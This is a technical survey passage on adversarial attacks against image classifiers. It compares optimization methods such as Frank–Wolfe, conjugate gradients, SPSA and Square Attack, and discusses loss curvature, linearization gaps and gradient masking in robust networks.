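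Even where the theorem holds, the gap can be zero at a point that isn't a global maximum. In the one-input example, the gap is zero at t = 0.1, although the error is at t = −0.1.

The best comparison on robust networks comes from Sriramanan and colleagues, who ran their guided attack with PGD steps and with Frank–Wolfe steps, keeping everything else the same, including the loss and the number of steps (100). On ten CIFAR-10 defences, the two versions gave accuracies within 0.11 percentage points of each other. The PGD version was stronger on seven networks and the Frank–Wolfe version on three. With only ten steps, they found Frank–Wolfe stronger, which fits the arithmetic about crossing the box. The choice of step therefore matters mainly when the attack is limited to a few steps, as it is in training.

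### Frank–Wolfe when the total change is limited

The method changes more when the budget limits the sum of all pixel changes. The best point for the linear approximation then puts the entire budget on the pixel value with the largest gradient, so a few steps alter only a few values. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tested this on undefended networks. With a total budget of 64/255 and ten steps, Frank–Wolfe lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 from 94.37% to 92.08%, while PGD lowered it only to 94.19%.

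Their PGD is a weak baseline under this budget. It changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 values in each image, while Frank–Wolfe changed 2.8 on average. On a linear score, spreading the budget evenly raises the loss in proportion to the average size of the gradient entries, while concentrating it raises the loss in proportion to the size of the largest entry. A PGD variant designed for this budget, such as the matching version of APGD, would have been a better test.

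The reported running times are also hard to interpret. One Frank–Wolfe step took 1.3 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 154, although each needs a single gradient and neither needs a slow projection. Most of that difference must come from the implementation.

Korotkova and Katrutsa also tried away steps, which can undo part of an earlier move towards a poor corner. They did not change the ResNet-56 result (92.10% after ten steps), and the attack with them was much slower because it handled one image at a time.

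### Conjugate gradients and the distance between steps

On a long, narrow ridge, successive gradients point back and forth across the ridge and an attack makes little progress along it. The conjugate gradient method reduces this zigzagging by adding a multiple of the previous search direction:

sᵗ = ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) + βᵗ · sᵗ⁻¹

The number βᵗ depends on how the gradient changed during the last step. The conjugate gradient method finds the optimum of a quadratic function of n variables in at most n steps, provided each step has the best length. The attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), called ACG, uses the same kind of direction but loses this guarantee, because the loss isn't quadratic and the attack has to stay inside S. If progress is poor at a set checkpoint, ACG halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

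ACG searches widely. When an attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount along the sign of its search direction, and most pixels have already reached a face of the box, those pixels can move only if that sign changes. ACG adds the previous direction to the new one, which can change many signs at once and so increase the distance between successive points.

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this distance matters. Its version of ACG, called ReACG, automatically adjusts the search direction and step size, which affect the distance most. ReACG was a stronger attack than ACG, especially on ImageNet models, and longer distances were associated with more varied network outputs. This agrees with Tashiro and colleagues' results for starting points. But distance alone can't be enough, since random noise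 travels a long way across the box and finds almost no adversarial examples.

### Random step sizes

A fixed step size can make an attack alternate between two points. Suppose the loss on a single input peaks at perturbation t = 0.025 and the classifier errs only when t is between 0.02 and 0.03. If PGD starts at 0 with steps of 0.04, it alternates between 0 and 0.04 and never finds the error. If the step length is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.08, each step has a 1/8 chance of landing in the interval, and 20 steps have a 93% chance of finding the error.

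The WITCHcraft attack of Chiang and colleagues draws such a random step for every pixel at every iteration:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + τᵗ ⊙ sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each entry of τᵗ is uniform between 0 and 2α, so the average step is the same as PGD's, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. On the two public networks from Mądry's group, the results with equal numbers of steps were:

| Network | Steps | PGD | WITCHcraft | Extra errors in 10,000 |
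|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% | 112 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% | 9 |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% | 84 |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% | 91 |

On CIFAR-10, almost all of WITCHcraft's gain over PGD disappears when both attacks run longer. On MNIST the gain persists, and with 40 steps WITCHcraft beat PGD's best result at every step size tried. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning PGD's step size on CIFAR-10 improved on the standard setting, so some of WITCHcraft's advantage over untuned PGD may be achievable without randomness.

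The distributionally adversarial attack of Zheng and colleagues changes the direction instead of the step length. It moves each perturbed image along its own loss gradient plus a term that depends on the other images and pushes similar ones apart. In single runs on the MNIST network, it was about two points stronger than PGD. It is unclear why the position of one digit should help an attack on another. Like random steps, the extra term might help simply by disturbing a direction that would otherwise lead to the same poor maximum.

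### Curvature

A second-order attack approximates the loss with a quadratic instead of a line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each gradient entry changes as each pixel changes. For a CIFAR-10 photograph it has 9.4 million entries, and for an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels about 22.7 billion. Computing it in full is rarely practical, but many methods need only its product with a vector v, which two gradients can approximate:

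Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h, for a small h

An attack that uses such products still counts as first-order under the definition used here, because it gets information about the network only through gradients. If curvature helped a lot, that would therefore be evidence against the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues rather than an exception to it.

For ReLU networks there is little curvature to use. The scores are linear between kinks, so the Hessian of the margin is zero wherever it exists. Cross-entropy does curve between kinks, through the softmax. If the scores there are Wx + b and p is the vector of class probabilities, its Hessian is

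H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine independent directions of curvature, however many pixels the image has, and it is close to zero when the network is confident. The curvature is never negative, so the loss has no isolated peak inside a linear piece.

The Hessian at a point also contains no information about kinks elsewhere in the box, and these kinks create many of the local maxima. In the one-input example, the margin's second derivative at t = 0 is zero, so the quadratic approximation is the same straight line that PGD follows, and it leads to the same wrong end of the interval.

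Trust-region methods maximize the approximation only within a small radius, then compare the predicted increase in loss with the actual one. The radius grows if the two agree and shrinks if they don't. This makes the step size easier to tune but doesn't help at t = 0 in the example, where the prediction for a move to the right is exact, so the radius grows and allows larger steps in the wrong direction.

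In *TEAM*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) optimize the full quadratic approximation with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns the limit on δ into a penalty. They argue that this avoids poor local maxima, and they report 100% success for untargeted attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A high success rate is unsurprising because the algorithm raises the limit on δ by 0.01 and tries again whenever it fails. The networks were also undefended, and almost any iterative attack succeeds on undefended networks.

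Because the Hessian is expensive, Qian and colleagues also propose a Gauss–Newton version. It replaces H with ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of a single class score or probability, and adds a multiple of the identity matrix to make the result invertible. But for any positive c,

(ggᵀ + cI)⁻¹g = g / (‖g‖² + c)

This is the ordinary gradient with a different length, so with one output the simplification removes all second-order information and leaves a rule for choosing the step size.

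### A general-purpose constrained solver

PGD normally stops after a fixed number of steps, even if the loss is still rising. Liang and colleagues ran APGD and FAB far beyond AutoAttack's default step limits on small samples of images. The number of steps each attack took to reach its best value varied widely from image to image, and the default limits often stopped the search too early.

Their alternative, PWCF, uses PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that allows kinks in both the loss and the constraints. PyGRANSO estimates curvature from how gradients change between steps and chooses each step length with a line search. It stops when the constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from stationary both fall below chosen tolerances, usually 0.01. A point is stationary when no small permitted move raises the loss to first order. If a run reaches its iteration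 limit first, the user can see from these two values that it hasn't finished.

Applying the solver directly was slow, so Liang and colleagues made several changes:

- They fold the thousands of limits on individual pixels into one constraint, the straight-line length of all the violations together.
- They cap the loss just above the point where an error is certain, at 0.01 for the margin and log K for cross-entropy. Without a cap, the solver can keep raising the loss while it neglects the constraints.
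- They run ten random starts for 40 iterations and continue only the most promising one, for up to 400.

The table compares the accuracy of defended networks under each attack. APGD and PWCF both use the cross-entropy and margin losses, and an image counts as an error if either loss leads to a misclassification. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | No attack | APGD | PWCF | APGD and PWCF |
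|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

PWCF is slightly stronger under the L2 budgets and weaker in the L-infinity box. Adding it to APGD lowers accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.40 points, and it takes about ten times as long. In the L-infinity tests, the loss matters much more than the solver. PWCF lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 88.71% with cross-entropy alone, but to 68.20% with the margin loss.

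An attack can pass the stopping tests without finding the worst change. Both ends of the interval in the one-input example would pass, because both are stationary. On the earlier classifier that rounds every pixel, even the starting point passes, because the gradient there is zero. The solver is most useful for budgets that PGD can't handle because no simple projection exists, such as limits on perceptual distance, a measure of how different two images look.

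### Networks that generate attacks

An attacker who has to perturb many images could train a second network to produce the perturbations. Generating an attack then takes one forward pass and no gradients. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, give a theoretical basis for this. They imagine PGD with infinitely small steps, which traces a continuous path:

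dx/dt = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) ⊙ (1 − J(x))

J(x) has an entry of 1 for each pixel that has reached its limit and 0 for each pixel that has not, so pixels stop at their limits while the rest keep moving. Haldar and Song add a term that pushes the path away from saddle points, which have zero gradient but are not maxima. Under smoothness assumptions, the map from each input to the end of its path is piecewise smooth, and they prove that a large enough ReLU network can approximate such a map as closely as desired.

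They call this flow the theoretically best attack, but it has PGD's main weakness. In the one-input example, the flow starting at t = 0 also ends at t = 0.1, so even a perfect approximation of it would miss the error.

Haldar and Song trained an attack network and a classifier against each other on artificial datasets with two input values per example. The learned attack caused fewer errors than PGD on the "circles" and "streaks" datasets and about as many on "moon". PGD had a somewhat unfair advantage because it could query the classifier for each test point and stop as soon as it succeeded. On two regression datasets, the learned attack was stronger than PGD at larger budgets. These results don't show that a learned attack would beat PGD on images, where the network would have to learn thousands of pixel changes and apply them to pictures it hasn't seen.

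### Estimating the gradient from loss values

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient without backpropagation. It draws a random vector v whose entries are each +1 or −1 and compares the loss on either side of the current point:

ĝ = v · (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / (2c)

The attacker averages this estimate over several draws and uses the result like an ordinary gradient. If the loss is linear, the difference equals 2c times v · g. Dividing by 2c and multiplying by vᵢ gives gᵢ plus terms from the other pixels, which have random signs and average to zero.

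With few draws, these contributions are large. Suppose all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 photograph have the same size. After 25 draws, which take 50 evaluations of the network, the noise in each estimated entry is still about 11 times the signal, and the estimate gets only 54% of the signs right. But moving 54% of the pixel values the right way and 46% the wrong way raises a linear loss by about 7% of the maximum, so a long series of such steps can succeed.

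Chen and colleagues used a similar estimate, with random vectors drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, and found that 25 draws can be enough in practice. On the undefended ImageNet network, their gradient-free Frank–Wolfe attack needed about 15,000 evaluations per image and succeeded on 97% to 98% of images. A PGD attack with estimated gradients succeeded on 88% and needed about 26,000. With true gradients, Frank–Wolfe needed fewer than five steps, so attacking without them takes far more computation on a network whose gradients are reliable.

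SPSA is more useful when a network's gradients are uninformative, because it measures the change in loss over a distance of 2c instead of the slope at a single point. On the classifier that rounds every pixel, for example, a large enough c pushes some pixels across the rounding threshold and changes the loss. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to lower the accuracy of several published defences almost to zero. Those defences had looked robust under gradient attacks mainly because their gradients were uninformative.

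### Random squares

Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, shifting every pixel value by +ε or −ε. At each step, it picks a random square, sets the shift for each colour channel in it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it makes the classifier's loss worse. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. A uniform square affects a convolutional network more than independent noise of the same size, because the network's filters combine neighbouring pixels and the changes within a square don't cancel.

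On the networks in the PWCF comparison, Square Attack was weaker than APGD under every budget. Liang and colleagues measured 71.6% accuracy under Square Attack on the CIFAR-10 network in the L-infinity box, about four points higher than under APGD. On ImageNet-100, accuracy was 59.9% under Square Attack and 45.20% under APGD, a difference of almost 15 points. These networks have informative gradients, so an attack that ignores gradients needs many more tries to find the same errors.

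### Searching over which units are on

A branch-and-bound attack uses the network's weights. Like an exact solver, it divides the box according to which ReLU units are on. But it can search the most promising parts first and stop at the first error, without proving that the remaining parts are safe.

Fixing a unit changes the direction of the search. In the one-input example, the unit's output is max(0, −t − 0.05), which is zero at t = 0. If the attack fixes the unit as on, it replaces this output with −t − 0.05, and the margin becomes −0.3 − 3.5t. Because the slope is now negative, the attack moves left from t = 0 to t = −0.1. The unit is also on at that point in the actual network, so the network makes the error that PGD missed from the same starting point.

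A real network has too many combinations to try them all. In 2022, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed BaB-Attack, which ranks parts of the search using bounds computed quickly on a GPU and explores only the best few at each level. It also runs attacks that take little compute, collects the failed attempts that came close, and searches around their patterns of active units. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples on hard inputs where attacks in pixel space had failed, and was more efficient than a general mixed-integer solver. The bounds loosen as networks get larger and deeper, so the approach works best on small networks, where exact verification is also most practical.

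### How much these methods add to gradient attacks

No method that goes beyond gradients consistently beats the best ensemble of first-order attacks on standard robust networks. Such methods usually add little on CIFAR-10. In AutoAttack's results, the other attacks in the ensemble, including Square Attack, exposed at most 24 errors in 10,000 images that targeted APGD had missed on the network from Mądry's group, and at most two on the TRADES network.

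The MNIST network from Mądry's group is a partial exception. Square Attack found about 200 more errors there than targeted APGD. But tuned PGD with many more restarts found slightly more than Square Attack, so gradients can be enough if the attacker has enough computation.

The rest of the ensemble finds more additional errors on networks where gradient attacks work badly. On Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 network, it exposed up to 280 errors that targeted APGD had missed. Gradient-free attacks are therefore more useful for checking whether gradients are reliable than for finding a slightly better maximum.

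## Curvature, local linearity and when gradients mislead

The gradient at a picture gives the exact rate at which the loss changes there, but an attacker can move up to ε away, and the rate may change on the way. Suppose that along one direction the loss changes by δ − 10δ², with δ between −0.1 and 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so if the slope stayed constant, a full step of 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.1. FGSM takes that step and gains nothing, because 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0. The loss peaks at δ = 0.05, where the gain is 0.025. PGD with small steps recomputes the slope after each step and turns back near the peak.

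Gradients are therefore a good guide across the whole of S only if the loss is nearly linear there.

### The linearization gap

The linearization gap γ is the largest difference over S between the loss and its first-order prediction:

γ = max_{δ∈S} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the original picture x. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use this quantity to bound the worst-case loss. For any δ in S, the loss is L(x) + g · δ plus a remainder, and by definition the remainder is at most γ. In the L-infinity box, g · δ is at most ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|, the increase that FGSM aims for. The sum Σᵢ|gᵢ| is the L1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁, so

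max_{δ∈S} L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ

Suppose the clean loss is 0.2, the gradient term is 0.3 and the gap is 0.1. The worst-case loss is then at most 0.6, which is below log 2 (0.693), so the picture has no adversarial example. If the gap is 0.5 instead, the bound is 1.0 and does not rule out an adversarial example, even though the gradient is the same. A small gradient is therefore evidence of robustness only if the gap is also small.

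The gap also limits how far a one-step attack can fall short of the maximum. The loss at the FGSM point is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and the true maximum is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the maximum. In the example with δ − 10δ², the gap is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2, but FGSM falls short by only 0.025.

Finding γ also requires maximizing over the box. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 gradient steps, and the estimate is too low if those steps miss the point where the prediction is worst. A small measured gap therefore suggests, but does not prove, that gradients are reliable.

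A provable limit on the gap γ has to come from the network's weights. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of straight-line distance, γ is at most M/2 times the squared length of the longest allowed δ. For a CIFAR-10 photograph at 8/255, this squared length is 3.02, so γ is at most about 1.5M. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives limits on curvature layer by layer and uses them to compute certified radii, which are distances within which no adversarial example exists. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the limit for the network is the sum of the limits for its layers. Curvature has no finite limit at a ReLU kink, so this approach needs smooth activation functions.

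### What smoothness proves about PGD

A limit M on how fast the gradient changes also lets us prove that a version of PGD converges. Each step of this version moves by 1/M times the raw gradient, then projects back into the box. Let d be the distance moved in one step. The projection ensures that the first-order prediction of the loss rises by at least M·d². Curvature can reduce this increase by at most M·d²/2, so the loss rises by at least M·d²/2.

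The loss can rise by at most R, the difference between its maximum in the box and its starting value, so the shortest of T steps has a squared length of at most 2R/(M·T). The steps therefore shrink toward zero, and a step has zero length only at a stationary point, where no small permitted change raises the loss to first order. For the loss δ − 10δ², M is 20 and the slope at the start is 1, so the first step has length 1/20 = 0.05 and lands on the peak.

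This argument doesn't cover the usual PGD, because it follows the signs of the gradient with a fixed step size. With steps of 0.04 on the same example, it alternates between 0.04 and 0.08 indefinitely. Shrinking the step size, as APGD does, fixes this.

Smoothness doesn't guarantee that the stationary point is the global maximum. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU in the earlier one-input example would make the margin smooth, but an attack starting at t = 0 would still move right and miss the error on the left. A global guarantee requires a further condition, such as a loss that is concave over the box or a small linearization gap.

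### Robust networks are closer to linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They started with a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, then trained it for 20 more epochs on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change to the input that alters the predicted label. Because a ReLU network's scores have no curvature between kinks, they measured how much the loss gradient changes over a short but finite distance. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature in the steepest directions, averaged over 100 random test images.

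The extra training also made FGSM almost as effective against the network as PGD. With a budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. We would expect such a small gap if the loss had become nearly linear, though an attack stronger than 20-step PGD might have widened it again.

Qin and colleagues measured the linearization gap while they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. They then attacked the trained networks with a separate run for each wrong class:

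| PGD steps in training | Linearization gap, order of magnitude | No attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

With one or two steps, training produced a jagged loss surface on which the training attack no longer worked, and the networks had no robustness. With four or more steps, the gap was about a hundred times smaller. When this failure happens suddenly in one-step training, it is known as catastrophic overfitting, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes penalizing the same linearization error to prevent it.

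If the estimate is right, a gap of 0.1 would put FGSM within 0.2 of the maximum cross-entropy. Even this small difference can determine whether an attack succeeds on images whose worst-case loss is near the error threshold.

### Training for low curvature

Low curvature could be a cause of robustness or only a side effect of PGD training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by lowering the curvature directly. Their theory treats the loss as exactly quadratic and measures δ by its straight-line length. Let c be the rise in loss needed for an error, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature. The smallest successful change then has a length of at least

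(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. Upward curvature brings the nearest error closer because the loss rises faster than its linear approximation. The formula does not cover errors where the quadratic approximation is inaccurate.

Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

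‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The direction z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h sets the distance. Curvature tends to be high in this direction, so penalizing it there addresses much of the problem with two gradient computations per update. CURE never trains on the loss at perturbed images and needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning on a pretrained network.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. A wider residual network reached 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with PGD training. With 100 steps, the wider CURE network's accuracy fell only to 41.1%. Lower curvature thus produces much, but not all, of the robustness of PGD training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poor settings may explain the difference. Qin and colleagues later ran stronger attacks on a published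 CURE network and measured 37.57% accuracy.

Local linearity regularization (LLR), from Qin and colleagues, penalizes the terms in their bound. For each picture, it searches for the δ where the linear prediction is worst, then adds two weighted penalties to the clean loss, one for the prediction error at that δ and one for the size of the predicted change, |g · δ|. This still requires a search over the box, but two steps can be enough. Under the strongest attack, a network trained with two-step LLR kept 44.50% accuracy, while one trained with two-step PGD kept 0%.

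For the comparison below, Qin and colleagues trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method, using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The weak attack takes 20 signed gradient steps. The strong attack raises the margin for 200 steps from each of 20 starts, and the very strong attack does this separately for every wrong class.

| Training method | No attack | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
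|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

PGD training has the highest accuracy under the weak and strong attacks but falls behind LLR and TRADES under the very strong one. Its accuracy drops by 8.0 points from the weak to the very strong attack, compared with 3.1 for LLR. Qin and colleagues suggest that PGD training may mask gradients to some extent. But most of the drop occurs when the attack switches to separate targets, and an attack on the margin can pick the wrong class even on a perfectly linear network. TRADES also has the smallest drop, 2.2 points, although it doesn't penalize the linearization gap.

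A larger LLR network reached 52.81% accuracy under attack, the only published figure in Croce and Hein's tests that AutoAttack did not lower. On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, at 4/255, LLR with two steps had 47.00% accuracy under the strong attack and PGD training with 30 steps had 39.70%. LLR took 7 hours to train and PGD took 36. At 16/255 neither method worked, with accuracy under attack of 6.1% for LLR and 6.3% for PGD. LLR's accuracy without an attack also fell to 51.2%.

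*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training.

### Stability and sensitivity in 2026 studies

Two studies from 2026 complicate the link between geometry and robustness, although neither measures the curvature of the loss directly. Durgule recorded how closely gradients align at successive PGD steps on Fashion-MNIST, which is a rough sign of how much the loss bends along the attack's path. Durgule describes the patterns as similar in PGD-trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy, and concludes that alignment doesn't measure robustness by itself. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks more clearly, but it measures whether the attack succeeds, so it isn't an independent sign of robustness.

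*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) measured how far a network's internal representation moves when the input changes slightly. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, PGD training at 4/255 reduced this sensitivity from 34.58 to 2.99. But the classes became less distinct. The average distance between images of the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres, rose from 1.093 to 1.353.

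Sensitivity corresponds to the size of a gradient, not how quickly it changes, so the result is more relevant to the term ε‖g‖₁ than to the gap. The result also concerns the representation of unmodified images, where a less tidy arrangement of classes doesn't imply more adversarial examples. Rajput's theorem covers only a linear model with Gaussian data, and the transformer experiment covers only one small setting.

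### Small losses, kinks and sudden gradient changes

Gradient attacks can fail even on networks that were not designed to resist them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) traced such failures to separate causes and corrected each one.

A very confident network has a cross-entropy close to zero, and rounding can then destroy the gradient. If a picture scores 400 for "cat" and 200 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed loss and its gradient are both zero. Dividing the scores by a constant or targeting the second most likely class restores the gradient, and targeting that class worked best. On a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalization, it reduced accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 6.26% to 0.10%. The uncorrected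 attack had as many random starts as the corrected one had attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

Kinks cause a different error. A ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient back, but a perturbation may switch it on. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, has the same problem when another value becomes the largest. In another small CIFAR-10 network, FGSM at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and changed which value was largest in 20.60% of the pooling units.

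Lee and Chandrakasan replaced both operations with smooth substitutes to compute the gradient, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original network. For a residual network trained on photographs of house numbers, this lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69%, but under PGD only from 4.06% to 3.79%. PGD takes smaller steps, so each step crosses fewer kinks.

Gradients can also be accurate at every point but change so quickly that an attack needs many steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, that grew stronger during training. After five steps of PGD, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network was also below 0.1%. Starting PGD in a direction of high curvature lowered its five-step accuracy to 4.82% with the same number of gradient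 computations, and a start based on an approximate inverse Hessian lowered it to 3.60%.

These errors can reverse a comparison between networks. Under PGD with an L2 budget, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust. After corrections for small losses and kinks, the difference was 0.41 points.

PGD-trained networks are affected much less. On one such CIFAR-10 network, the corrections lowered accuracy under PGD from 65.58% to 64.82%. Corrected PGD still misses some errors that exact solvers find. On an MNIST network with certified training and a budget of 0.4, accuracy was 54.96% under ordinary PGD and 54.09% under corrected PGD, while the exact robust accuracy was 52.40%, so the corrections found about a third of the errors that ordinary PGD missed.

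### Defences that obstruct the gradient

Gradient masking is worse when a defence creates it by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscated gradients and describe three types, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation such as rounding. The attacker runs the real network forwards but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
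- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence changes the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which estimates the gradient of the average loss.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long loop of computations before classifying. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable, so that the gradient needn't pass through the loop.

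BPDA depends on using the substitute only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward computation, the attack was much weaker or failed completely.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under their new attacks, four of the seven had 0% accuracy, two had 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. One of the other two defences, PGD training by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and showed no sign of obfuscated gradients. This supports the view that PGD training usually leaves gradients informative, but only for the L-infinity budget used in training.

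Adversarial logit pairing shows that a loss surface can mislead a gradient-based attack even when the network contains no operation that breaks the gradient. It trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that it raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), later work got around the defence by running PGD for more steps. The loss surface was bumpier than that of the baseline networks, with small gradients near the starting point.

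Mosbach and colleagues also found that adversarial logit pairing was not much better than adversarial training alone. They recommend searching over PGD's settings as well as adding restarts, since networks trained with the less compute-intensive forms of logit pairing looked robust under the default settings.

Knowing about these failures hasn't been enough to prevent them. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020 and blamed incomplete evaluations. They note that earlier evaluation papers had mostly shown that a defence fails and said less about how to construct the attack.

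The set S can also make gradients poor guides. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) studies attackers who rotate and shift a picture, and finds that gradient attacks do much worse than other searches. MNIST has fewer local maxima than the other datasets, but large flat regions stop the gradient attack. The attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, so trying a grid of combinations is practical.

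### MNIST networks that learned to mask gradients

Training with strong first-order attacks doesn't always prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained MNIST networks with PGD in the L-infinity box at ε = 0.3, then attacked them under L1 and L2 budgets. Gradient attacks mostly failed, but attacks that use only the predicted label succeeded. With all attacks combined, accuracy under an L2 budget of 2 was 11.3%.

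They found the reason in the first layer, which had learned threshold filters of the form

z = max(0, α · (pixel − ε)), with α > 0

Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An L-infinity attacker can raise them only to 0.3, where the filter's output is still zero, so the filter provides real protection. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can raise four black pixels to white, or more than 40 of them just past the threshold. But the loss looks like a step, with zero gradient until a pixel reaches the threshold, so PGD's gradient steps don't move it.

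Random starts hardly help. A random perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07, and only about one start in a hundred would raise any black pixel above 0.3.

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against first-order attacks under all three budgets at once. These networks resisted L-infinity attacks with the same thresholds, which hid the gradient from the L1 and L2 attacks used in training. Gradient-free attacks reduced one network's accuracy to 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also often found masked gradients in MNIST networks trained in these ways, and the results varied greatly with the training settings.

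Training against L1 or L2 attacks alone seemed to give real robustness. This is surprising because gradient masking would have achieved a lower loss. The network trained only on L-infinity attacks masked its gradients, and it had a lower loss on first-order L1 and L2 examples than the networks trained on those attacks.

This failure may be largely specific to MNIST, where thresholds are unusually useful. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that setting every input pixel to black or white gives an ordinary MNIST network about as much L-infinity robustness as PGD training does. Doing the same to colour photographs would destroy much more information, because their pixels take values across the whole range. Thresholds may also explain some of why gradient attacks struggle against the public MNIST network inside the box it was trained on. A dark grey pixel with a value of 0.1 can reach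 0.4, but the network's filter gives no gradient below 0.3.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a network's gradients mislead an attack:

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
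5. A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

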